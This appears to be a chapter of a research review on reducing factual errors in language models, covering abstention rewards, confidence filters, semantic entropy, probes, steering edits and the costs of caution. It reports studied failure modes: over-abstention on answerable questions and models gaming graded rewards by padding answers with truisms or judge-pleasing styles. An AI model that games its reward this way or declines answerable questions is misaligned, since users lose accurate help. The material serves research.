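The average reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), which pushes the report towards the true chance q from either side, and no factor like P(1 − P) cancels the push. The average reward changes with q at the rate α − 1 + 2c. If α is greater than 1, this rate is positive at every confidence, so the model always gains by answering better. With α = 1, the reward is the one Damani and colleagues use plus a constant, and the incentive to improve disappears at a confidence of 0. The harmful k = 2 setting corresponds to α = 0.5.

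With α = 2, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers it released rose from 47% to about 80%. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, the model ended up releasing 98% of its answers with an accuracy of 94%. In these experiments, the confidence report came from a simple calculation on the model's internal state, not from a number the model wrote. The experiments also used only one family of models, short questions and a mixture chosen to meet the conditions for collapse. The collapse and its cause are well established in that setting, but no one has yet shown how often collapse happens when models can abstain in their own words.

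### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer may not need to retrain the model if the decision to answer depends only on whether its confidence passes a cut-off. Terven and colleagues compared the options on Qwen3-14B, without giving it documents, at confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Their score is the threshold rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong answer scores −0.85, and abstaining scores 0.

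The simplest method they tested that did better than abstaining is a calibrated filter:

1. The unmodified model writes an answer.
2. The same model reads the question and answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The program records how strongly it favours "True" over "False".
3. A formula with two constants, fitted on 500 questions with known answers, turns this into a probability of being right.
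4. The program shows the answer if the probability is above the threshold and otherwise says "I don't know".

They also trained a selector, a small add-on that judges the model's answers. It learned from 8,000 such answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain, in four variants with three runs each. The table averages results over the two thresholds. "Answered" is the share of questions for which the user sees an answer.

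| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Filter without calibration | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
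| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Calibration alone made a losing filter useful on TriviaQA. The selector gave about 26 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 for the calibrated filter, with the same number of wrong answers (between 4 and 5). Refitting the filter's formula on the selector's 8,000 examples did not improve the filter, so the selector must have learned to use information in the questions and answers that the filter's single number leaves out.

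None of the researchers' changes to the reinforcement-learning method gave a reliable improvement, and results varied a lot between runs. One difficulty is that the advantage formula subtracts the mean reward. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and the subtraction cancels the change. The model therefore learns how much errors matter only from groups that include an abstention. Each run used only 504 questions, so a longer or better-tuned run might do more. But the twelve runs took almost 24 hours, while the three selector runs took less than two hours.

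All the methods scored lower on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, than they would have by abstaining every time. The filter and selector were calibrated only on TriviaQA, and even the selector was wrong on 43% of the NQ-Open answers it released. Some of these errors came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial human check raised the selector's score, but not above zero.

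The calibrated filter is enough when answers are short, the application can hide them, and the developer has a few hundred graded questions similar to those users will ask. It also lets the developer change the threshold without retraining. A developer who needs a strict threshold is better off training a selector. At 0.85, the calibrated filter released answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, while the selector released answers to 21% of them and was wrong on 11% of those.

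Training the model makes more sense than adding a filter when the model also has to learn to use documents, since TruthRL produced more correct answers in that setting and a filter can only hide wrong ones. Training is also better for long responses that mix known and unknown facts, because hiding a whole biography over one doubtful date would also hide the facts the model knows. A company that releases an open-weight model cannot rely on a filter, because people who download the model may run it without one.

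## Detecting and correcting errors from a model's internal signals

A filter that withholds doubtful answers needs a good estimate of which ones are wrong. Terven and colleagues got this estimate by having the model judge its own answer. Researchers can also compare repeated answers to the same question, or read the numbers the network computes while it writes. Some also change those numbers to change the answer.

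### Measuring disagreement between answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model may give a different one if asked again. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation in three steps:

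1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. The researchers used ten samples.
2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.
3. The program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, needs only the share of samples in each group (p₁, p₂ and so on):

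semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked ten times which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The right answer is St Louis.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 St Louis, each worded differently | 0 |
| 7 St Louis, 2 Chicago, 1 London | 0.80 |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 |
| 10 Chicago | 0 |

Entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30 in the first row, although every answer meant the same thing. An application could withhold an answer or run a search whenever the semantic entropy exceeds a chosen cut-off.

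Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.69 for entropy based on wording. Self-judgement seemed to improve with model size, so semantic entropy's lead may be smaller in today's models.

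The grouping step can cause false alarms. Llama 2 sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the program put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may differ only in what they mention first. For biographies of 21 people, the researchers extracted 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This process is thorough but takes a lot of computation.

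### Reading the network directly

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many statements already labelled true or false, and fit a weight to each position in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces these numbers anyway.

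Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate probe on every attention head in LLaMA-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens in the text. The researchers used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, and held back a fifth of them for checking. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

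Li and colleagues found that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and took this as a sign that the model has information it fails to use. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe choosing at random between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time, while a model that has to write an answer would rarely be right by chance.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity for a single answer, whether the semantic entropy would be high. The developer needs repeated samples only for the training examples, and nobody has to mark answers right or wrong.

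Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe trained to predict correct answers had an average AUROC of 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements did not generalize to negated ones. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" may misjudge "Paris is not in Spain". Later work traced this failure to the network's geometry, where truth seems to need two dimensions rather than one.

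Neither semantic entropy nor a probe reliably detects errors that a model makes consistently and confidently. If a model wrongly answers "Chicago" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, and a probe trained to predict entropy would miss the error too. Probes trained on truth labels have a better chance, since Li and colleagues' best probe recognized many popular misconceptions. But a probe can only use differences inside the network, and a false claim that the model learned in the same way as true ones may be indistinguishable from them.

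Semantic entropy also does badly on questions that have no answer. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, its AUROC averaged 0.53 over ten models, barely above chance. One likely reason is that ten "I don't know" responses have an entropy of zero, just as ten matching answers do.

### When a detector reasons before deciding

A detector can also be a language model that judges an answer it didn't write. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning before giving a verdict makes such detectors more accurate on average but worse at catching errors when few false alarms are allowed.

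Each detector received a question, a document and an answer, and had to decide whether the document supported the answer, so this tested for faithfulness errors. The researchers used the probability of the verdict "FAIL" as a warning score. Normally, the detector flags an answer when this score is above 50%. They also raised the cut-off until the detector flagged at most 1% of the faithful answers, and measured what share of the errors it still caught.

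The table gives percentages first without reasoning, then with reasoning. Lynx-8B is a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for this task, and the others are general reasoning models.

| Detector | Accuracy | Errors caught at 1% false alarms | Errors caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
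| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| K2-Think | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 | 69.6 → 68.2 |

Chegini and colleagues tested ten detectors on this task. Reasoning raised accuracy in nine of them, but all ten caught a smaller share of errors with reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate. The loss was tiny for K2-Think, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it had mostly disappeared.

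The strict cut-off matters because errors are usually a minority. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are unfaithful. At its normal cut-off, Lynx-8B with reasoning would catch about 41 of them but also flag about 164 faithful answers, so four out of five flagged answers would be faithful. At a cut-off that flags only 1% of faithful answers, it would wrongly flag about ten answers and catch 18 unfaithful ones with reasoning or 23 without.

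Reasoning has this effect because it pushes the scores towards 0 or 100%. When the researchers interrupted detectors at successive points in their reasoning, the estimated probability of an error rose steadily towards 100% on answers that the detectors ended up flagging wrongly. A cut-off strict enough to remove a false alarm with a score of 99% would also miss many real errors.

The averages combine datasets with very different results. On questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 71% of errors with reasoning and 27% without, at a 1% false alarm rate. On financial documents, Lynx-8B caught at most 8% with or without reasoning, too few to be useful. Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it gave QwQ-32B the best result on the Covid-19 questions, 79%, but required running the detector twice.

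Detectors of harmful content showed the same pattern. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to recognize unsafe text was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 76.9% accurate without it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, it detected 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

### Pushing a model towards true answers

If a probe can find a direction in the network's activity that separates true from false statements, adding that direction while the model runs might make its answers more truthful. This is a form of steering. Li and colleagues' method, Inference-Time Intervention, works as follows:

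1. Rank the attention heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best ones, 48 in the main experiments.
2. For each of these heads, average its output over true answers and over false answers. The line from the false average to the true one is the "truthful" direction.
3. Measure how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, as a standard deviation σ.
4. Each time the model produces a token, add α × σ × direction to the head's output, where α is a strength that the developer chooses.

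Li and colleagues mostly used an α of 15 or 20, which pushes the selected heads' outputs far outside their usual range. Because the added amounts are constant, a developer can store them in the model's parameters, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

The table shows the original results on TruthfulQA as percentages. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The first score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

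| Model | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

A shift in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's combined score only to 31.2%, so the choice of direction matters. But the gains were much smaller in multiple choice, where the model has to favour a true answer over false ones and cannot become vague. Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score. A simpler method, putting worked examples in the prompt, also did better on LLaMA-7B. Its combined score was 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention, when both used the same 5% of TruthfulQA questions.

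The directions also came from TruthfulQA, though not from the questions used for testing. On three other tests, the same shift raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points, which suggests that the directions capture something more general than the style of one dataset. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used several orthogonal probes instead of one and raised Llama-2-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 40.8% to 74.5%.

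Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, tried to change truthfulness without disturbing the rest of a sentence's meaning. They trained an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses the model's internal activity and can rebuild it, with one compressed form for meaning and another for truthfulness. Training on contrasting true and false answers separates them in the truthfulness form and gives a direction from false to true. While the model runs, TruthX shifts the model's activity along that direction. This raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models.

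Reversing the direction makes the model less truthful, which is good evidence that the direction affects the content of answers. ICTNLP, the research group, gives an example on its *TruthX* code page in which Llama-2-7B-Chat is asked which UFO report was later proved to involve aliens. The unedited model lists famous cases as though some had been confirmed. With the reversed edit, it describes an alien that spoke to farmers in clicks and whistles. With the truthful edit, it denies that any sighting has been shown to involve aliens, but the answer's opening sentence is garbled and seems to say that no accepted scientific evidence involves living organisms.

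That page also gives different settings for the two kinds of test. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit strength is 4.5 for multiple choice but only 1.0 when the model writes its own answers. A multiple-choice gain is therefore a poor guide to what a user of the edited model would see.

There is little evidence that either method's gains carry over to recent models. The 13 models in the TruthX release have 6 to 13 billion parameters and belong to the generation of Llama 2 and the first Mistral. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reused the official TruthX code, trained parameters and settings on Llama-2-7B, so it neither reproduced the method from scratch nor tested a newer model. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) applied a related shift to Llama-3-8B, but only for one type of fact, the language a person speaks. *TruthFlow*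 (2025) reports that its gains carry over to unfamiliar subjects, but it calculates a separate correction for each question, so it does not confirm that one fixed direction is enough.

Outsiders cannot run these edits on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2, because they cannot access the models' internal activity. Results from 2023 models that answered a third or a half of the questions truthfully may not hold for current models. Anyone applying the methods to a current open-weight model would need to retest them and check whether they change safety refusals.

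### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question. They used two models from each of five families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4) and 1,000 questions, some of them unanswerable, from each of three datasets.

The margin compares a model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain. It is the score of the most likely first token of an answer minus the score of the most likely of 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unclear". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

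To find the parts responsible, the researchers selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model from its attention heads and its feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. They multiplied each candidate's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Leaving the model's own parameters unchanged, they trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates twice more, once with pressure to open them all and once with pressure to close them all. They classified parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting answers, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. Together these parts form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up 2% to 12% of each model's heads and blocks, with a median of 5.2%.

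Amplifying these parts did change behaviour. The table shows averages over the ten models, in per cent.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Abstention-promoting parts × 3 | 19.7 | 41.5 |
| Answer-promoting parts × 3 | 41.8 | 21.0 |

Each intervention removed about as many errors of one kind as it added of the other. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the total error rate stays at about 31% in all three rows. Amplification changed how often the models answered, but did not make them better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

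Removing the parts gave less consistent results. Removing the abstention-promoting parts switched an average of 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, which fits their label. But two models account for most of that average, and in four of the ten models, more decisions switched to abstaining than to answering. Removing the answer-promoting parts also made models answer more, switching 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random parts.

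The experiments are good evidence that the circuit influences the decision, but the names of its two halves oversimplify what they do. The gating method sorts parts by whether they raise the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so a part can be labelled abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards answering on both, as one does in the researchers' worked example.

Measuring the circuit was more useful than amplifying it. A small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's parts made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen parts scored 69.4%. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the network's activity without locating a circuit, scored 79.2%, so most of the gain is possible without finding one.

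Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, with needless abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier's overall accuracy implies that it still let through about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. Some of those may not be real failures. For example, one question labelled unanswerable is whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and many readers would accept Llama 3B's answer of "yes".

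On two datasets that the classifier had not been trained on, its average gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. Their results therefore do not show that reading this circuit would stop a model from inventing a date when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

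## What fewer errors cost in correct answers and general skill

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified parts of the commit-abstain circuit, models became more cautious but no better at telling which questions to decline. Even with methods that do improve this judgement, a model that abstains more often withholds some answers that would have been right. Some methods have also made models vaguer in conversation or worse at maths.

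### Caution, judgement and knowledge

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it will give 57 + 12 = 69 correct answers and 31 wrong ones on average. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it will average 57 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. Abstaining removes 28 errors and 12 correct answers without changing the model's knowledge.

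The table compares this choice with some alternatives.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct if forced to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 |
| Abstains on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 69 |
| Abstains on 40 questions at random | 41 | 19 | 40 | 69 |
| Abstains only on its 30 worst guesses | 66 | 4 | 30 | 69 |
| Learns more and answers every question | 81 | 19 | 0 | 81 |

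The fourth row assumes that the model has a 90% chance of answering ten of the 40 hard questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the other thirty. A model that can tell these groups apart can abstain on only the thirty, which loses 3 correct answers instead of 12. In the last row, the model has learned enough to get 60% of the hard questions right, so it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones without abstaining. Forcing a model to answer every question shows whether it has gained knowledge or only changed when it abstains, because only new knowledge raises the number in the last column.

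A poorly calibrated model can choose badly between answering and abstaining. If the model were wrongly 80% confident on the 40 hard questions, it would answer them even under a penalty of 3 points for each error, and would lose 72 points on them. Correcting its confidence would let it abstain, again without teaching it any facts.

The number of correct answers a model loses by being more cautious depends on which answers it withholds. Withholding an answer with a chance q of being right removes 1 − q errors and q correct answers on average, or (1 − q)/q errors for each correct answer lost. That is 19 errors at a 5% chance, 2.3 at 30% and 1 at 50%. A model that withholds its worst guesses first can therefore remove its first errors while losing few correct answers, but it loses more correct answers per error removed as it becomes more cautious.

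### More and less cautious versions of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, its net score (correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions) was 57, or 0.57 on Anthropic's scale. This was slightly lower than Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error. A net score of 57 allows at most 21.5 wrong answers per 100 questions if the model never abstained, and one fewer for every two abstentions.

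Since the two net scores are nearly equal, the extra wrong answers must roughly balance the extra correct ones. This would happen if Mythos 5.1 had simply started answering questions it had about an even chance of getting right. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, each extra pair of one correct and one wrong answer would lower the score by two points, so a user who needs few errors would prefer the older model. Artificial Analysis also measured slightly higher accuracy for the new model's public version, Fable 5.1 (67%), than for Fable 5 (65%). But lucky guesses also raise accuracy, and neither company has published a test in which both models had to answer every question.

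Mythos 5.1 was more reliable than previous models in some ways. In Anthropic's automated audit, it was less likely to misrepresent files, tool outputs and earlier messages, or to claim it had finished a task when it had not.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 differed in knowledge as well as caution. Anthropic tested both on four sets of factual questions for its *System Card* (2026) on Mythos 5, published in June. Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining when it was uncertain. Mythos 5 scored well above it on all four sets because it answered more questions correctly, but Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on three of them.

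### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, set out to reduce errors in two finished models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, without damaging their other abilities. Their training works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. For each response, a program picks the eight most relevant passages from up to ten web pages that the researchers saved for that prompt.
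3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the response and the passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The response earns 1 if the larger model finds none, and 0 if it finds any.
5. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely, while a KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

Chen and colleagues call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Claims that the passages neither support nor contradict do not lower the reward, and neither does "I don't know". An abstention therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer, and only the drift penalty encourages the model to keep answering.

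A standard result about such penalties shows how this can work. If training could find the ideal solution for each prompt, it would multiply the original probability of every response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With the β of 0.001 that the researchers used for Qwen3-8B, wrong answers would almost disappear, while correct answers and abstentions would keep their original proportions. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers it wrongly 70% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. The trained model would answer correctly two times in three and abstain otherwise. If the original model were right only 1% of the time and still abstained 10% of the time, the trained model would abstain on ten out of eleven attempts. Real training stops well short of this solution, and because all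 questions share the same parameters, it could still push a model towards the abstention collapse that Che and colleagues studied.

The researchers compared the binary reward with several alternatives, including preference tuning on pairs of more and less factual responses and a graded reward called VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in per cent. In the first four rows, lower is better.

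| Test | Original | Preference tuning | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| False claims in other long answers | 47.6 | 39.8 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Wrong answers, PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2 | 65.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat responses) | 54.7 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
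| Arena-Hard (quality of chat responses) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 87.2 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Minerva (harder maths) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 83.5 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 67.4 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

The binary reward removed the most errors on all four factual tests and left maths and code at least as good as before. Instruction-following scores fell by two points. The average across all ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 to 62.2, whereas the graded reward lowered it to 59.6. The 4-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2, while its false claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. None of the ten tests covers harmful requests.

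Wrong answers on short questions fell almost entirely because of abstention. The next table, partly calculated from the published rates, shows the results per 100 questions.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, binary reward | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, original | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
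| GPQA, binary reward | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

On PopQA, the model lost 2.4 correct answers while avoiding 44.4 wrong ones, or about 18 errors avoided for each correct answer lost. On GPQA, it avoided fewer than 5 errors for each correct answer lost. It therefore chose well when to abstain, especially on PopQA, where only about one in 20 of the answers it withheld would have been right. When told to guess, it did as well as before, so training had taught it to withhold answers without erasing facts. But it still gave more wrong answers than correct ones on PopQA, and would have had a better net score if it had abstained every time.

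The evidence that general skills survive is good, but weaker than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a model version lost more than 10% on any of the general tests, so they used the same tests to help choose the model and to evaluate it. This rule does not seem to have worked for the model trained with the graded reward, whose AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. A developer who cares about another skill, such as translation, would have to test it separately.

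### Why a graded reward made answers worse

A graded reward encourages a model to add claims that are easy to get right, though it seems fairer than a binary reward because a response with one mistake is better than one with ten. Suppose a response contains eight true claims and two false ones, for a score of 0.8. Adding ten truisms raises the score to 0.9 without fixing either error. Under the binary reward, the padded response still scores 0, and the model has to remove or correct both errors to score higher.

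The models trained with VeriScore drifted in this direction. Chen and colleagues found that they wrote general, superficial descriptions where the models trained with the binary reward gave specific details. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge how helpful a response is, which explains why their scores fell while maths and code scores hardly changed.

Quality still suffered when the researchers turned the graded score into a yes-or-no reward, giving 1 for any VeriScore above 0.5, because the underlying score remained sensitive to style. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model produced true but less relevant statements. Using a factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same Qwen3-32B also failed, because the model learned to write in styles that Qwen3-32B rated higher. The binary reward's advantage therefore seems to come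 both from judging the whole response and from withholding partial credit.

When the reward was based only on a language model's rating of each response's general quality, false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by just 0.1 points out of 10.

### Loss of detail in long answers

A weakness of the binary reward is that a model can get a higher average reward by writing less, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a response with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, but a response with thirty claims only 21% of the time.

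This happened when the drift penalty was too weak. In one comparison, a strength of 0.001 led to short, uninformative responses with few errors, while at 0.003 the responses stayed useful. The main results for Qwen3-8B nevertheless come from a strength of 0.001, so a developer cannot copy the setting from one experiment to another and has to check the responses.

With a suitable penalty, training removed little true detail. Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Judges on AlpacaEval preferred the model's shorter responses 59.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% before training, even without correction for length.

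That is a very favourable trade-off, but Qwen3-8B made many false claims to begin with. A stronger model whose biographies are already 95% correct would have fewer false claims to drop, and more of its doubtful claims would be true, so it would probably lose more true details for each error avoided. The count would also show no loss if a biography replaced a scientist's main discovery with the name of their university.

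### How maths training reduced abstention

Training for one skill can also increase factual errors. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied how using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning affects abstention. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had an answer. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know.

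To test the models, OpenAI's o3-mini was used to rewrite some problems so that nobody could solve them. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. A model with the usual training assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37, which works if the numbers run from 27 to 44.

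Abstention fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On a set of maths word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The largest relative falls were above 80%. The models were already poor at abstaining before training.

Binary grading, which Kalai and colleagues criticized, explains the change. If every training problem is solvable, this grading never rewards abstaining, so the model gets no incentive to check whether a problem can be solved.

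As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earns a reward. The table compares results from ordinary training and from this mixture, in per cent. The last column averages the published results of five maths tests.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable maths problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on solvable maths problems |
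|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 34 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49 → 47 |

For the three larger models, a small change to the training data raised abstention far above its original level but lowered maths scores by two to four points. The smallest model's abstention on maths barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data, at which point it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable test questions.

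The results on factual questions are weaker evidence than they look, because they come only from questions that have no answer, such as where all the aliens are. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything outside maths would have scored 100%. The maths results do not have this problem, because the same models still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

Adding more unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on solvable ones further. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. The reward explains some of this loss. Suppose a share f of the problems is unanswerable and the model cannot tell which ones. If it would solve a solvable version of a problem with probability q, attempting the problem earns (1 − f) × q on average and abstaining earns f. Abstaining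 earns more whenever q is below f/(1 − f), which is 11% when f is 10%, 43% when f is 30%, and 100% when f is half. A model that recognizes unanswerable problems can avoid this loss by abstaining only on those, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% whatever the mixture.

### Which losses a better reward can avoid

Abstention inevitably loses some correct answers, because a model that cannot tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones has to withhold both. Changing the reward can prevent this loss only if it also improves the model's judgement or knowledge. This probably explains the correct answers that Qwen3-8B lost on PopQA and GPQA, though better judgement could have saved some of them.

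The decline in chat quality under VeriScore was avoidable, because the binary reward removed more errors from the same model without lowering quality. Models also stopped abstaining during maths training, which was avoidable too, because the training had never rewarded them for abstaining. Son and colleagues' first round of tuning lowered maths performance, but their second round reversed the decline.

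The loss of two to four points of maths accuracy under Song and colleagues' remedy is harder to classify. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the problems that o3-mini had rewritten to be unanswerable and found that about 13% were faulty, in some cases because they could still be solved. Training on the solvable ones rewards a model for giving up on problems it could solve. The unanswerable problems also replaced ordinary ones, so the models got less practice. Cleaner data and a longer training run might recover some of the loss, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

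Checking facts always takes some computation, though a good design can reduce it. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B compare the whole response with the evidence in one pass, instead of checking each claim separately as VeriScore does, which made the process two to four times faster. They still needed four copies of Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the larger model they were training. Song and colleagues' remedy needs no fact-checker during training, because a simple program can recognize "I don't know". Their runs took about 70 hours of processor time on A100 chips for the smallest model and 150 for the others. All of this computation is for training. The finished models answer without searching or checking, and Qwen3-8B's chat responses became shorter, so they take less computation to produce.

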